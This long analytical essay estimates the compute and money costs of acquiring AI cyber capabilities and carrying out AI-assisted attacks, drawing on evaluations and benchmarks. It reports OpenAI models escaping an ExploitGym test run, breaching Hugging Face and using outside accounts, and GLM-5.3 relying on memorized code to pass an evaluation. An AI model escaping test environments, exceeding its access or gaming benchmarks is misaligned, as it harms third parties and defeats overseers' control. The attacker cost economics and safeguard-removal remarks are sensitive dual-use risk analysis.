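Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, may show a limit to what distillation transfers. In the joint government tests, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome on a set of 41 software-exploitation tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the gap, noting that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. This is plausible because a student model learns from the outputs it is given, and a provider that blocks requests for attacks also keeps successful attacks out of those outputs. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into cyber skills.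 If distillation does explain the gap, $5 million might buy a good general-purpose model without the dangerous capability the copier wanted.

### Stealing the weights

Theft avoids this problem because the thief gets the model itself, with all its capabilities. If the developer has never offered the model to the public, theft may also be the only way to get those capabilities without training a comparable model.

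Stolen frontier weights have no market price, so the cost of obtaining them depends on how well the developer protects them. RAND's categories give a rough scale. If a company's security would stop a crime syndicate with a $1 million budget (OC3) but not a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency with a $10 million budget (OC4), theft would cost somewhere between $1 million and $10 million. If a $5 million operation had a one in four chance of succeeding, each success would cost $20 million on average, assuming the developer didn't improve its security after the failures. That is still less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for training.

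However, few actors could do it. A company with $20 million can't simply buy the people, tools and years of preparation that RAND's OC4 category includes. The leading cyber nations already have all three, so money hardly constrains them.

A thief also needs hardware to run the model. The monitoring and filters on the developer's servers don't come with the weights, which makes the stolen copy easier to misuse than rented access. The thief gets only one version and would have to break in again to get the next.

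### Waiting for an open-weight model

An actor willing to wait may be able to obtain the capability for almost nothing if somebody releases an open-weight model that has it. The length of the wait depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a simple way to calculate the lag: take the release date of an open model and subtract the earliest date on which a closed model had scored at least as well. For GLM-5.2, this gives 3.4 months. The result is the time since closed models reached the same level, so it doesn't tell us how much better the best closed model has become in the meantime.

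Epoch AI uses a more elaborate version of the calculation with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. A model counted as significantly better if the open model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. The average lag between the two dates was four months.

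That definition of catching up is generous. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. This was above the 149.7 of GPT-5.1, released the previous November, but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, released five days after GPT-5.1. On those scores, K2.6 was about five months behind.

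Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too low. Closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may be due to hosting companies, whose badly configured services can lower an open model's score.

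A lag in cyber skills is more useful for estimating a cyber threat than a lag in general ability. AISI tested models' cyber skills with 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded novice could do to those that need an expert, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. AISI also gave the models simulated networks to attack, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

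Different methods can also give different lags for the same model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks, but Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put it about eight months behind overall. Even when the lag is short, the difference in ability can be large. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the latest estimate, a lag of six to seven months in October 2026 for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on an index of cyber skills.

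| Source | What it compared | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | general ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | general ability | best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter definition |
| Digital Watch, reporting CAISI | general ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| AISI | short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
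| Epoch AI | cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's main caveat is that a past lag doesn't predict the next one. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in cyber capability in April 2026, and AISI would not say whether open models would match them as quickly as they had matched earlier ones. It also says its results can't be applied to other capabilities, so the lag of four to seven months can't be used as an estimate for biology, for instance.

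Later tests give mixed evidence about whether open models have caught up with those advances. In July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, better than GLM-5.2's 11 but well short of the best American models' 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open model released in August, on the exploitation benchmark that K3 had done poorly on. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, almost as many as the 56 for Mythos Preview, a model from about four months earlier, in April.

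An open-weight model that matches an earlier closed model's benchmark score may not match its skill. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. When GLM-5.3 looked for flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code, code memorized during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Closed models also use memorized code, but a later model has had more opportunity to be trained on the material in a public benchmark. In a separate set of 13 simulated attacks, GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

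### Running the model

A large model is expensive to host even if its weights are free. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has released K3's weights and that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so just holding the model would take 35 H100s. In practice, an actor might rent five servers with eight chips each, for $118 an hour at $2.95 per chip. Buying the servers would cost $1.2 million, at $30,000 per chip including its share of the server.

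Most users can avoid running the model on their own hardware by paying a company to host it. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens would cost $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' advertised prices. An actor who worries about being watched has more reason to use private hardware. Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply.

### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

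If no open model has the capability yet, an actor could try to add it by fine-tuning. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on 100 million tokens would take about 15 H100-hours, or $45, although a small run would probably use the chips less efficiently than this estimate assumes. Reinforcement learning costs much more. For MiniMax's M1 model, that stage of training cost $0.53 million. The actor also needs suitable training data or tasks, which may be much harder to get than the compute.

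Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much fine-tuning could increase the model's capabilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a capable adversary would, training the model to be as good as possible at biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on relevant tasks and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking-competition challenges. They then compared the fine-tuned models with other open and closed models.

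Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biological capability available from open-weight models. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

The study is a good test of what an adversary could have done with gpt-oss in 2025, because OpenAI had far more expertise and compute than most adversaries would. But the company was assessing its own product, and it tested only two subjects. Better training methods could later produce a more capable model from the same weights, and stronger open models soon appeared. On Epoch AI's index, the larger version of gpt-oss scores 140.8 and Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6.

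GLM-5.3 shows what further training can do with a stronger base. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. On 100 exploitation tasks devised by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded in 4%, while GLM-5.2 had solved none. An outsider with GLM-5.2's weights therefore had a base model that could learn the new skill, at least with an AI company's data, staff and compute. This doesn't mean a hobbyist could have produced GLM-5.3 for $45.

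### Small models on ordinary hardware

Some harmful uses may not need a model near the frontier. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper by a RAND researcher, argues that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters already make several kinds of fraud and manipulation affordable to almost anyone. Using scores for more than 5,000 open models, the paper finds that the size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. Small models may gain more advanced capabilities too. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up to a frontier model's performance within a year.

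Puri then estimated how much compute a harmful campaign would take. Puri took real cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, and divided each into the text, images and audio that an AI model would have to generate. Puri measured the compute needed for each kind of output on a V100, an old Nvidia data-centre chip, and added up the results. Since nobody knows exactly how long the messages or how detailed the images would be, Puri varied both in a simulation to get a range.

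One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, would be enough for most of the range. Neither was subject to US export controls. Ten V100s would exceed the highest estimate for every campaign, and Puri says such a system would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. That price is within the OC2 budget of a lone professional.

Because the campaigns were only simulated, the results show that ordinary hardware could generate enough material, but not that the material would deceive enough people. Puri acknowledges that models of this size aren't fully proven to be good enough, but cites experiments as evidence that they are. In one, a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people could identify fake images only about 60% of the time. The evidence on phishing is weaker because it comes from Claude 3.5, a much more capable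 closed model. Puri notes that small open models have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a public ranking, but that ranking measures which answers users prefer, not how well a model deceives people.

The compute estimate leaves out the accounts, contact details and way to collect the money that a real campaign would also need. If compute isn't what limits these campaigns, restricting it would do little to stop them and could do a lot of harm elsewhere. Puri measured several ordinary workloads, including transcribing calls and predicting protein structures, and each needed more compute than any of the simulated campaigns.

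## The cost of finding and carrying out a cyberattack

An actor who has a capable model still has to pay to use it. One attempt at a cyberattack may cost only a few dollars, but most attempts fail, and the attacker pays for the failures too. Published prices range from under $1 to $20,000, partly because only some include failed attempts.

### Cost per success

The simplest way to include the failures is to calculate the *cost per success*:

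Cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If an attempt costs $5 and one in ten works, each success costs $50 on average. Quoting $5 would leave out the cost of the failed attempts.

An unlucky attacker will need more attempts than the average. The number that gives a 95% chance of at least one success is:

Attempts needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − success rate) ≈ 3 ÷ success rate

So being nearly certain of success costs about three times the average. Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of working, regardless of how the others went, and that a failure has no consequence beyond the compute it used. These assumptions are reasonable for someone searching a copy of a program on their own computer, but less so for an attack on a live network, where a failed attempt may alert the victim.

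### A thousand searches of OpenBSD

The best-documented costs come from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total, or less than $20 each, and produced several dozen findings at a few hundred dollars per finding.

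The most serious flaw, which was 27 years old and has since been fixed, would have let an attacker remotely crash other people's machines. The run that found it was one of a thousand and cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known beforehand which run would find the flaw.

Suppose that a run costs $20 and that one in a thousand finds a flaw this serious. An attacker's chances then depend on the budget:

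| Budget | Runs | Chance of at least one such find |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| $10,000 | 500 | 39% |
| $20,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| $60,000 | 3,000 | 95% |

A lone professional with $10,000, the OC2 budget on RAND's scale, would have about a 40% chance of succeeding, even though the average cost is twice that. If ten such people tried independently, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Comparing the average cost with a single actor's budget can therefore understate a threat.

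The success rate is also very uncertain because it comes from a single find. With one success in a thousand runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000. At $20 a run, the average cost per find could be anywhere from $3,600 to $790,000. A lone professional could afford the lower figure, while the upper one would take most of a crime syndicate's $1 million.

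Even this range is calculated as if the runs were interchangeable, but Carlini and colleagues assigned each run a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A run's success probably depended mainly on which file it was assigned. Two thousand more runs over the same files might only find the same flaws again. The estimate is better read as a rough price for searching similar software than as the price of finding another serious flaw in OpenBSD.

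Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, cost about $10,000, which is consistent with $20 a run. The runs found several important flaws, but Carlini and colleagues don't say how many, so we can't calculate the cost per flaw. One had gone unnoticed for 16 years, and Anthropic thinks it would be difficult to turn into a working attack.

These searches also benefited from software that could automatically confirm most of the errors the model reported. No such check exists for mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, so somebody has to examine each report. The compute figures exclude the pay of the outside professionals Anthropic hired to check its most serious findings before sending them to developers. An attacker doesn't need to report findings to developers but still has to know which ones are real.

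### Turning known flaws into exploits

An *exploit* is code that uses a flaw to gain something, such as control of a machine. Attackers often write exploits for flaws that the developer has already fixed, because many users are slow to install the fix.

Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. It selected 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each, succeeding more than half the time. Of the two successes the report describes, one cost under $1,000 at list prices and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. Both exploits let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it, but only if the machine had a setting enabled that is disabled on most well-protected machines.

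Neither price includes failed attempts. If half the attempts worked and failures cost as much as successes, the cost per success would be up to $2,000 or $4,000, depending on the exploit. But the researchers chose these two exploits because they best showed the model's abilities, so a typical one may have cost less. Anthropic hasn't published the total cost of all 40 attempts, which is needed to calculate the average cost per success.

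When every attempt fails, the formula gives only a lower bound on the cost of a success. Mythos Preview found Linux flaws that an outsider could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans produced no working exploit. After 3,000 failures, the success rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If each scan cost $20, as it did on OpenBSD, a success would probably cost at least $20,000, and it might be impossible no matter how much was spent.

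A model that costs more per attempt can still cost less per success. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, produced two working exploits for the Firefox browser in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when the researchers repeated the experiment. If the number of attempts was the same, Mythos Preview could have cost five times as much per attempt and still cost about one-eighteenth as much per exploit. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so neither model's success rate would carry over to an ordinary user's computer.

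### What a larger budget buys

CyberGym is a benchmark in which a model reads a description of a known weakness in real software and has to reproduce it. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 28.9% of the tasks with a limit of $2 per task, and 66.7% with 30 tries per task. The blogger dyb estimates in *Attacker Work Effort Finally Has a Unit* that the 30 tries cost about $45.

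| Budget per task | Tasks solved | Budget per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 28.9% | $7 |
| $45 | 66.7% | $67 |

The larger budget more than doubled the number of successes but made each one about ten times as expensive. The additional successes cost $114 each. A real attacker could spend less by stopping after the first success.

The results also show the limits of the simple formula. If every try at every task had a 28.9% chance of working, 30 tries would solve more than 99.9% of the tasks. But a third remained unsolved, presumably because some were too hard for the model however often it tried. An average success rate on a mixed set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to the cost of breaking into a particular well-defended target.

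A better model needs fewer retries. According to notes by hugobowne on Anthropic's documentation, Opus 4.6 scored 67% on CyberGym with one attempt per task, matching Sonnet 4.5's score with 30 attempts. Mythos Preview scored 83%.

According to dyb, AISI found a similar effect in its simulated network attacks. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, with no sign of levelling off up to 100 million. On that pattern, increasing the budget from $10 to $100 helps about as much as increasing it from $100 to $1,000. Attackers who spend more do better, but each additional dollar helps less. A test that stops at a small budget will also underestimate what the same model could do for someone willing to spend more, and dyb points out that spending more takes no skill.

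An attacker can also use compute to improve the agent before deploying it. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei describes a Princeton experiment with a budget of eight hours on one H100 chip, or under $36. The researchers compared several ways to use that budget, including repeated attempts, better instructions and fine-tuning the model on its own successes. The most effective methods raised the agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% over the baseline.

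The attacker pays for such improvements once and can use them many times:

Cost per success = preparation cost ÷ number of successes + cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Preparation that costs $36 adds 36 cents to the cost of each success if it is spread over a hundred successes. The Princeton study also distinguished between targets that reset after every attempt and targets that keep the changes the agent made. Simple repetition works best on targets that reset, but a company's network usually doesn't.

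### Measuring a defence by the attacker's bill

If tokens are a reasonable measure of the attacker's effort, they could also measure how well a defence works. dyb proposes running the same attacks with a defence switched on and then off, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the token costs. With failures included, this gives:

Cost multiplier = cost per success with the defence ÷ cost per success without it

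For example, if attempts cost $10 each and the defence cuts the success rate from 20% to 5%, the cost per success rises from $50 to $200, a multiplier of four.

Cryptographers have known for decades that each extra bit of key length doubles an attacker's work. dyb argues that researchers have carefully measured how much software defences slow down the computer, but have published almost nothing on how much these defences add to an attacker's work.

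Researchers could run the experiment with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 fixed flaws that lets them turn some defences on and off (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). With the defences off and two hours for each flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws in the intended way, while Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Running both models again with the defences on would give a multiplier for each.

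The two multipliers could be very different. Carlini and colleagues expect models to weaken defences that work mainly by making attacks tedious, but not those that put up a hard barrier. A defence that makes an attack much more expensive with Opus 4.6 might barely raise the cost with Mythos Preview, so anyone publishing a multiplier would need to name the model and the date. If the defence stopped every attempt, the experiment could only give a minimum for the multiplier.

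Attackers can also go around a defence. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times through the intended flaw and reached the goal another 69 times through a different one. If a defence makes one route a hundred times more expensive, but another route costs only twice what the first one did, an attacker can take the second route and pay only double. Defenders would therefore learn more from testing a whole system than from testing one defence on one flaw.

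### The BIS price of $50 to $10,000

In July 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published much-simplified cost estimates for a cyberattack. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that on other frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 on cheaper ones such as Grok or DeepSeek. The paper's views are not necessarily those of the BIS.

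These prices are based on an assumed 100 million tokens per attack, the number AISI allows for one attempt at its 32-step simulated attack, so they appear to be prices per attempt. If a third of attempts with Mythos Preview succeeded, each success would cost $15,000 to $30,000, which is more than RAND's lone professional could afford. Kimi K3 completed the simulation in one of its ten attempts, so its cost per success would be about ten times its price per attempt.

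The $50 figure is the least informative. The bulletin's results for this simulation cover only Anthropic and OpenAI models, and only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 achieved a full takeover. Aldasoro and colleagues present no evidence that Grok or DeepSeek could do it, so the 100 million tokens that $50 buys might not produce a successful attack.

The BIS token prices, however, look too high. AISI put the cost of 100 million tokens at about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. The BIS figures imply $1,000 to $2,000 on a slightly later Opus model and at least $50 on DeepSeek. The most likely explanation is that an AI agent rereads the same text many times during a long task, and providers charge much less for repeated text. Aldasoro and colleagues say their price depends on the mix of input and more expensive output, but they don't mention such discounts. Their estimate may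 therefore overstate the cost of an attempt and understate the cost of a success, and the two errors would cancel out only by coincidence.

### The comparison with human hackers

In *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, Goldman (2026) reports that AI agents completed a set of security challenges for under $50, while human researchers would typically have cost close to $100,000. The *Fortune* article relies on interviews with staff at Wiz, a cloud security company, and Irregular, an AI evaluator.

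The companies' own study, Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, supports the $50 figure. Three models from 2025 solved nine of ten challenges, each a test website containing a flaw modelled on a real one. Including failed runs, six challenges cost less than $1 per success and three cost between $1 and $10, so all nine together cost at most $36. On the three more expensive challenges, a run cost about $2 and succeeded 30% to 60% of the time.

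The $100,000 figure is much weaker. The study lists the *bug bounties*, or rewards, that companies paid for the original flaws. These add up to $92,300, including $12,000 for the challenge that no model solved. The study doesn't give the cost of a human team, and the *Fortune* figure probably comes from the bounty total. But a bounty mostly reflects what a flaw is worth to the company, not the hours spent finding it. An experienced tester solved the challenges before the models tried them. If each had taken a full day at $1,000 a day, the tester's work would have cost $10,000.

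In a real investigation described in the same study, an AI agent failed to find how an intruder had got in after about an hour and 500 actions. A human found it in around five minutes, which at any plausible wage cost less than running the agent.

The study's results are not enough to support Goldman's suggestion that criminals no longer need to choose their targets carefully because every exposed system is now worth testing. Every test site had a flaw, and the agent received a clear signal when it had succeeded. When the researchers gave the agents a whole domain to search instead of a single site, the cost per success rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5, and the agents didn't find all nine flaws. Wiz Research and Irregular say that mass scanning needs a separate cost calculation. If only one real website in a thousand had a suitable flaw, and a $2 run found it half the time, each success would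 cost $4,000.

The cost figures also exclude building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying a human operator. Both companies sell security services and benefit when customers worry about AI attacks. This is a reason to check the comparison with humans carefully, though the study openly reports its agents' failures.

### Small models and the missing search

Shortly after Anthropic published its results, a security company called AISLE argued that much cheaper models could do similar work. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models it tested detected a 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had highlighted. One of them cost $0.11 per million tokens, or $11 for 100 million.

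However, AISLE had picked out the relevant code first. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models received detailed help on where to look and what kind of flaw to find. Mythos Preview had searched hundreds of files without being told either. Leaving out the cost of the search repeats the mistake of quoting $50 for the OpenBSD flaw, because most of the money is spent searching code that has no flaws.

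*System Over Model* reports a later, more convincing test in which AISLE's scanning tool repeatedly found the same FreeBSD flaw without hand-picked code, again using small models. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* puts the cost of that search at under $100. When clearbluejar tried the tool on about 50 files with two open-weight models, both at first appeared to miss the flaw, but a rerun called that result into question. The files came from the part of FreeBSD already known to contain the flaw, so this search wasn't completely blind either.

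Small models are also inconsistent. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that one open-weight model worked out the OpenBSD flaw in a single run, while another, which had done well on FreeBSD, classified the same code as safe. In another company's tests, Opus 4.6 found the flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 never did. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw can't tell in advance which model will find it. But running ten models at $100 each would cost $1,000, a twentieth of what Anthropic's OpenBSD search cost.

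False alarms could easily use up that saving. If a cheap model scans 10,000 files and wrongly reports a flaw in 2% of them, an expert has to dismiss 200 false reports. At $50 worth of time each, that costs $10,000, far more than the compute. A low price per token is therefore most useful to attackers who can check findings automatically or recognise bad ones quickly.

AISLE builds a system that works around a model, so it has an interest in showing that the system matters more than the model. Its results still suggest that finding some serious flaws costs far less than $20,000. The results are weaker evidence about exploiting those flaws. Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD flaw and wrote a working exploit without human help, whereas Opus 4.6 needed human guidance to exploit the same flaw.

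### Why the list price isn't the true cost

Almost all these figures use the prices that developers charge their customers, which include a profit. *The Information* reported that OpenAI's margin on compute had reached 70%, up from 52% a year earlier (cited in Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*). At a 70% margin, tokens with a list price of $20,000 cost the provider $6,000. Anthropic's margin may be different, but its thousand runs on OpenBSD presumably cost it less than an outside customer would have paid.

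An attacker might pay more than the list price because of resellers and banned accounts, or pay nothing by using a stolen account. In April 2026, the list price for Mythos Preview was of little use to most people because Anthropic wouldn't sell them access.

Rented servers cost the same whether the open-weight model running on them is working or idle, so an attacker who keeps them busy may pay much less per token than one who rents them for a few attempts. The list price is convenient for comparing models, but we can't use it to work out what a particular attacker spent.

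### From a finding to a completed attack

The usual evidence for a software flaw is a *proof of concept*, which shows that somebody can trigger the flaw. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may still be unable to use it to cause harm. They describe a second benchmark, ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. Every model they tested could trigger flaws, but only Mythos Preview gained full control of the component, using 21 of the 41. For the other models, the cost of triggering a flaw would not have indicated the cost of a successful attack.

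Most attacks take more than a flaw in one program. The intruder may have to get into the network, gain more control and move from machine to machine before reaching anything valuable. If an attack has 32 steps and each has a 95% chance of working, the whole attack succeeds 19% of the time. If the chance at each step falls to 90%, the attack succeeds only 3% of the time, and the cost per success rises about sixfold. A capable agent can do better by retrying a failed step, provided that the failure hasn't exposed it.

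Recent models sometimes complete such sequences in AISI's simulations, but a real attacker may have just one chance to use an exploit before the victim notices and fixes the flaw. Cheng and colleagues say this is why reliability matters so much for exploits that people buy and sell. In a laboratory, an exploit that works half the time may cost only twice as much per success as one that always works, but against a target that allows one attempt, it gives the attacker a 50% chance, and spending more compute afterwards can't improve that.

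Attacks on *smart contracts*, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, have fewer steps between the exploit and the payoff. Given eight attempts at each of 12 contracts that real thieves had exploited in 2026, Mythos Preview took a simulated $35 million. This figure assumes that the thief could collect the money at the prices of the day. Cheng and colleagues don't give the compute cost, but it would have to be enormous to make attacks on this scale unprofitable.

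### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to estimate the cost of a real attack, even afterwards. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test run on ExploitGym and were looking for the test's answers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and that most of these failed.

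No estimate of the attack's cost appears to have been published, and the number of actions isn't enough to calculate one. If each action used 10,000 tokens, the total would be 176 million. That would cost about $150 at AISI's price for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but $8,800 to $17,600 at the BIS price for Mythos Preview. The 10,000 figure is a guess, and one of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never sold, so it had no list price.

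To calculate the cost per success, OpenAI would have to add the cost of similar test runs in which the models never broke out to the cost of those five days. There was also no plan or budget to compare with the result, because nobody had set out to attack Hugging Face.

The cost of the investigation is easier to estimate. OpenAI said in early August that it had already used 3 million GPU-hours to examine more than 7 billion log entries. Three infrastructure experts told Forlini that this compute was worth between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips, and Forlini considers about $7 million a safe estimate. At the November 2026 price of $2.95 an hour for an H100, 3 million GPU-hours would cost $8.9 million. OpenAI may not have spent any extra money, though, if it took the compute from its research budget.

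If the attack cost $17,600, a $7 million investigation would have cost about 400 times as much. That ratio isn't a fair measure of attackers' advantage over defenders, since OpenAI was also looking for other breaches and had found models using accounts on four outside services. But part of the imbalance probably applies to other attacks too, because an AI agent can abandon a failed action at once, while investigators have to read it to find out whether it failed. Hugging Face had to reconstruct only the 17,600 actions from its own breach, and according to dyb even that was impractical by hand, so the company used AI models.

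## What the compute bill leaves out

A compute-cost estimate helps an analyst judge who could pay for the compute behind an attack, but it is very little help in judging who could carry out the attack or who would want to. To predict how many attacks a capability will lead to, the analyst also has to count the actors who could get it and judge how many would use it to do harm and how often they would succeed.

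### From a price to a number of attacks

A simple model puts these judgements together. It covers each class of actor in turn, such as hobbyists, criminal groups and states, and adds up the results:

Expected attacks a year = Σ (number of actors × share willing × chance of success)

The number of actors is how many could get the capability, and the share willing is the fraction of them who would attempt an attack in a given year. A fall in compute cost mainly raises the number of actors. It can also raise the chance of success, because attackers can afford more attempts. It probably has much less effect on how many people want to cause harm.

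Suppose ten actors have a capability and each has a 1% chance of using it for an attack in any year. On average, they make one attempt every ten years. The price then falls and 10,000 more actors get the capability, each with only a 0.1% chance of attacking in any year. The newcomers make an average of ten attempts a year, a hundred times as many as the original group, even though each newcomer is a tenth as likely to attack.

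Adding a chance of success lets us compare this fall in cost with an improvement in the best model:

| Situation | Actors | Share willing | Chance of success | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original actors | 10 | 1% | 50% | 0.05 |
| Original actors with a perfect model | 10 | 1% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Newcomers with a cheap model | 10,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.5 |

The perfect model adds 0.05 successful attacks a year, while the cheap one adds 0.5, even though the newcomers usually fail. A fall in cost can therefore matter more than a rise in peak capability.

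Differences in the damage per attack can reverse this conclusion. If an attack by one of the original ten costs its victims $10 billion and an attack by a newcomer costs $100 million, the expected damage is $500 million a year from the original actors and $50 million from the newcomers. The result also depends heavily on the share of actors willing to attack, which is the hardest number to estimate. If one newcomer in 100,000 were willing rather than one in 1,000, the newcomers would make 0.1 attempts a year, the same as the original ten.

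### Estimating the risk from computer worms

A worm is a malicious program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, tried to put real numbers into a model of this kind. They looked at worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines. The best-known examples are WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, which they estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively.

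Their model multiplies capability, willingness and damage for each class of attacker. Capability depends mostly on what they call an *elite exploit*, which gives an attacker a high degree of control over widely used software without the victim doing anything. Using RAND's actor categories, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and *superforecasters*, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The survey also gave rough numbers for the hobbyists and lone professionals whom RAND had not counted.

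The percentages below are median estimates from the authors, the experts and the forecasters, in that order:

| Class | Number of actors | Chance that at least one would launch a worm within a year if able | Chance that a given actor can develop an elite exploit within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | about 1 million | 99%, 90%, 99% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Lone professionals | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85%, 85%, 99% | 0.1%, 0%, 0.5% |
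| Groups of about ten experienced hackers | 100 to 1,000 | 4%, 60%, 90% | 6%, 1%, 25% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10 to 50 | 4%, 57%, 18% | 33%, 27%, 70% |
| The most capable states | about 5 | 3%, 35%, 5% | 95%, 94%, 95% |

The classes most likely to contain a willing attacker are the least capable. However, the willingness column reflects both how willing a class's members are and how many members it has. A class with a million members is likely to contain somebody willing even if hardly any of them are. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate term for the number of actors might have been better.

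We can roughly separate the two by assuming that actors decide independently. An 85% chance of at least one willing lone professional then corresponds to an average of 1.9 willing people a year, or between one in 5,000 and one in 50,000 of them. For the most capable states, the paper's 3% estimate corresponds to about one in 160. A state is therefore far more likely than a lone professional to want to launch a worm, but lone professionals as a class would supply about sixty times as many willing attackers. That ratio is about four using the experts' medians and about ninety using the forecasters'.

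Compute explains little of why lone professionals don't already launch worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. According to press reports, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) spent almost a year on the exploit that both worms later used. Halstead and Righetti assume that one to five people worked on it and put the cost at $182,000 to $910,000, all of it wages and overheads, whereas RAND's lone professional has a budget of $10,000.

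Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for such an exploit. If tens of thousands of lone hackers could produce one, the supply would be enormous and the price would collapse. The price is an imperfect guide to the development cost, but unlike a compute bill, it reflects how rare the necessary skill is.

### If AI removed the hardest step

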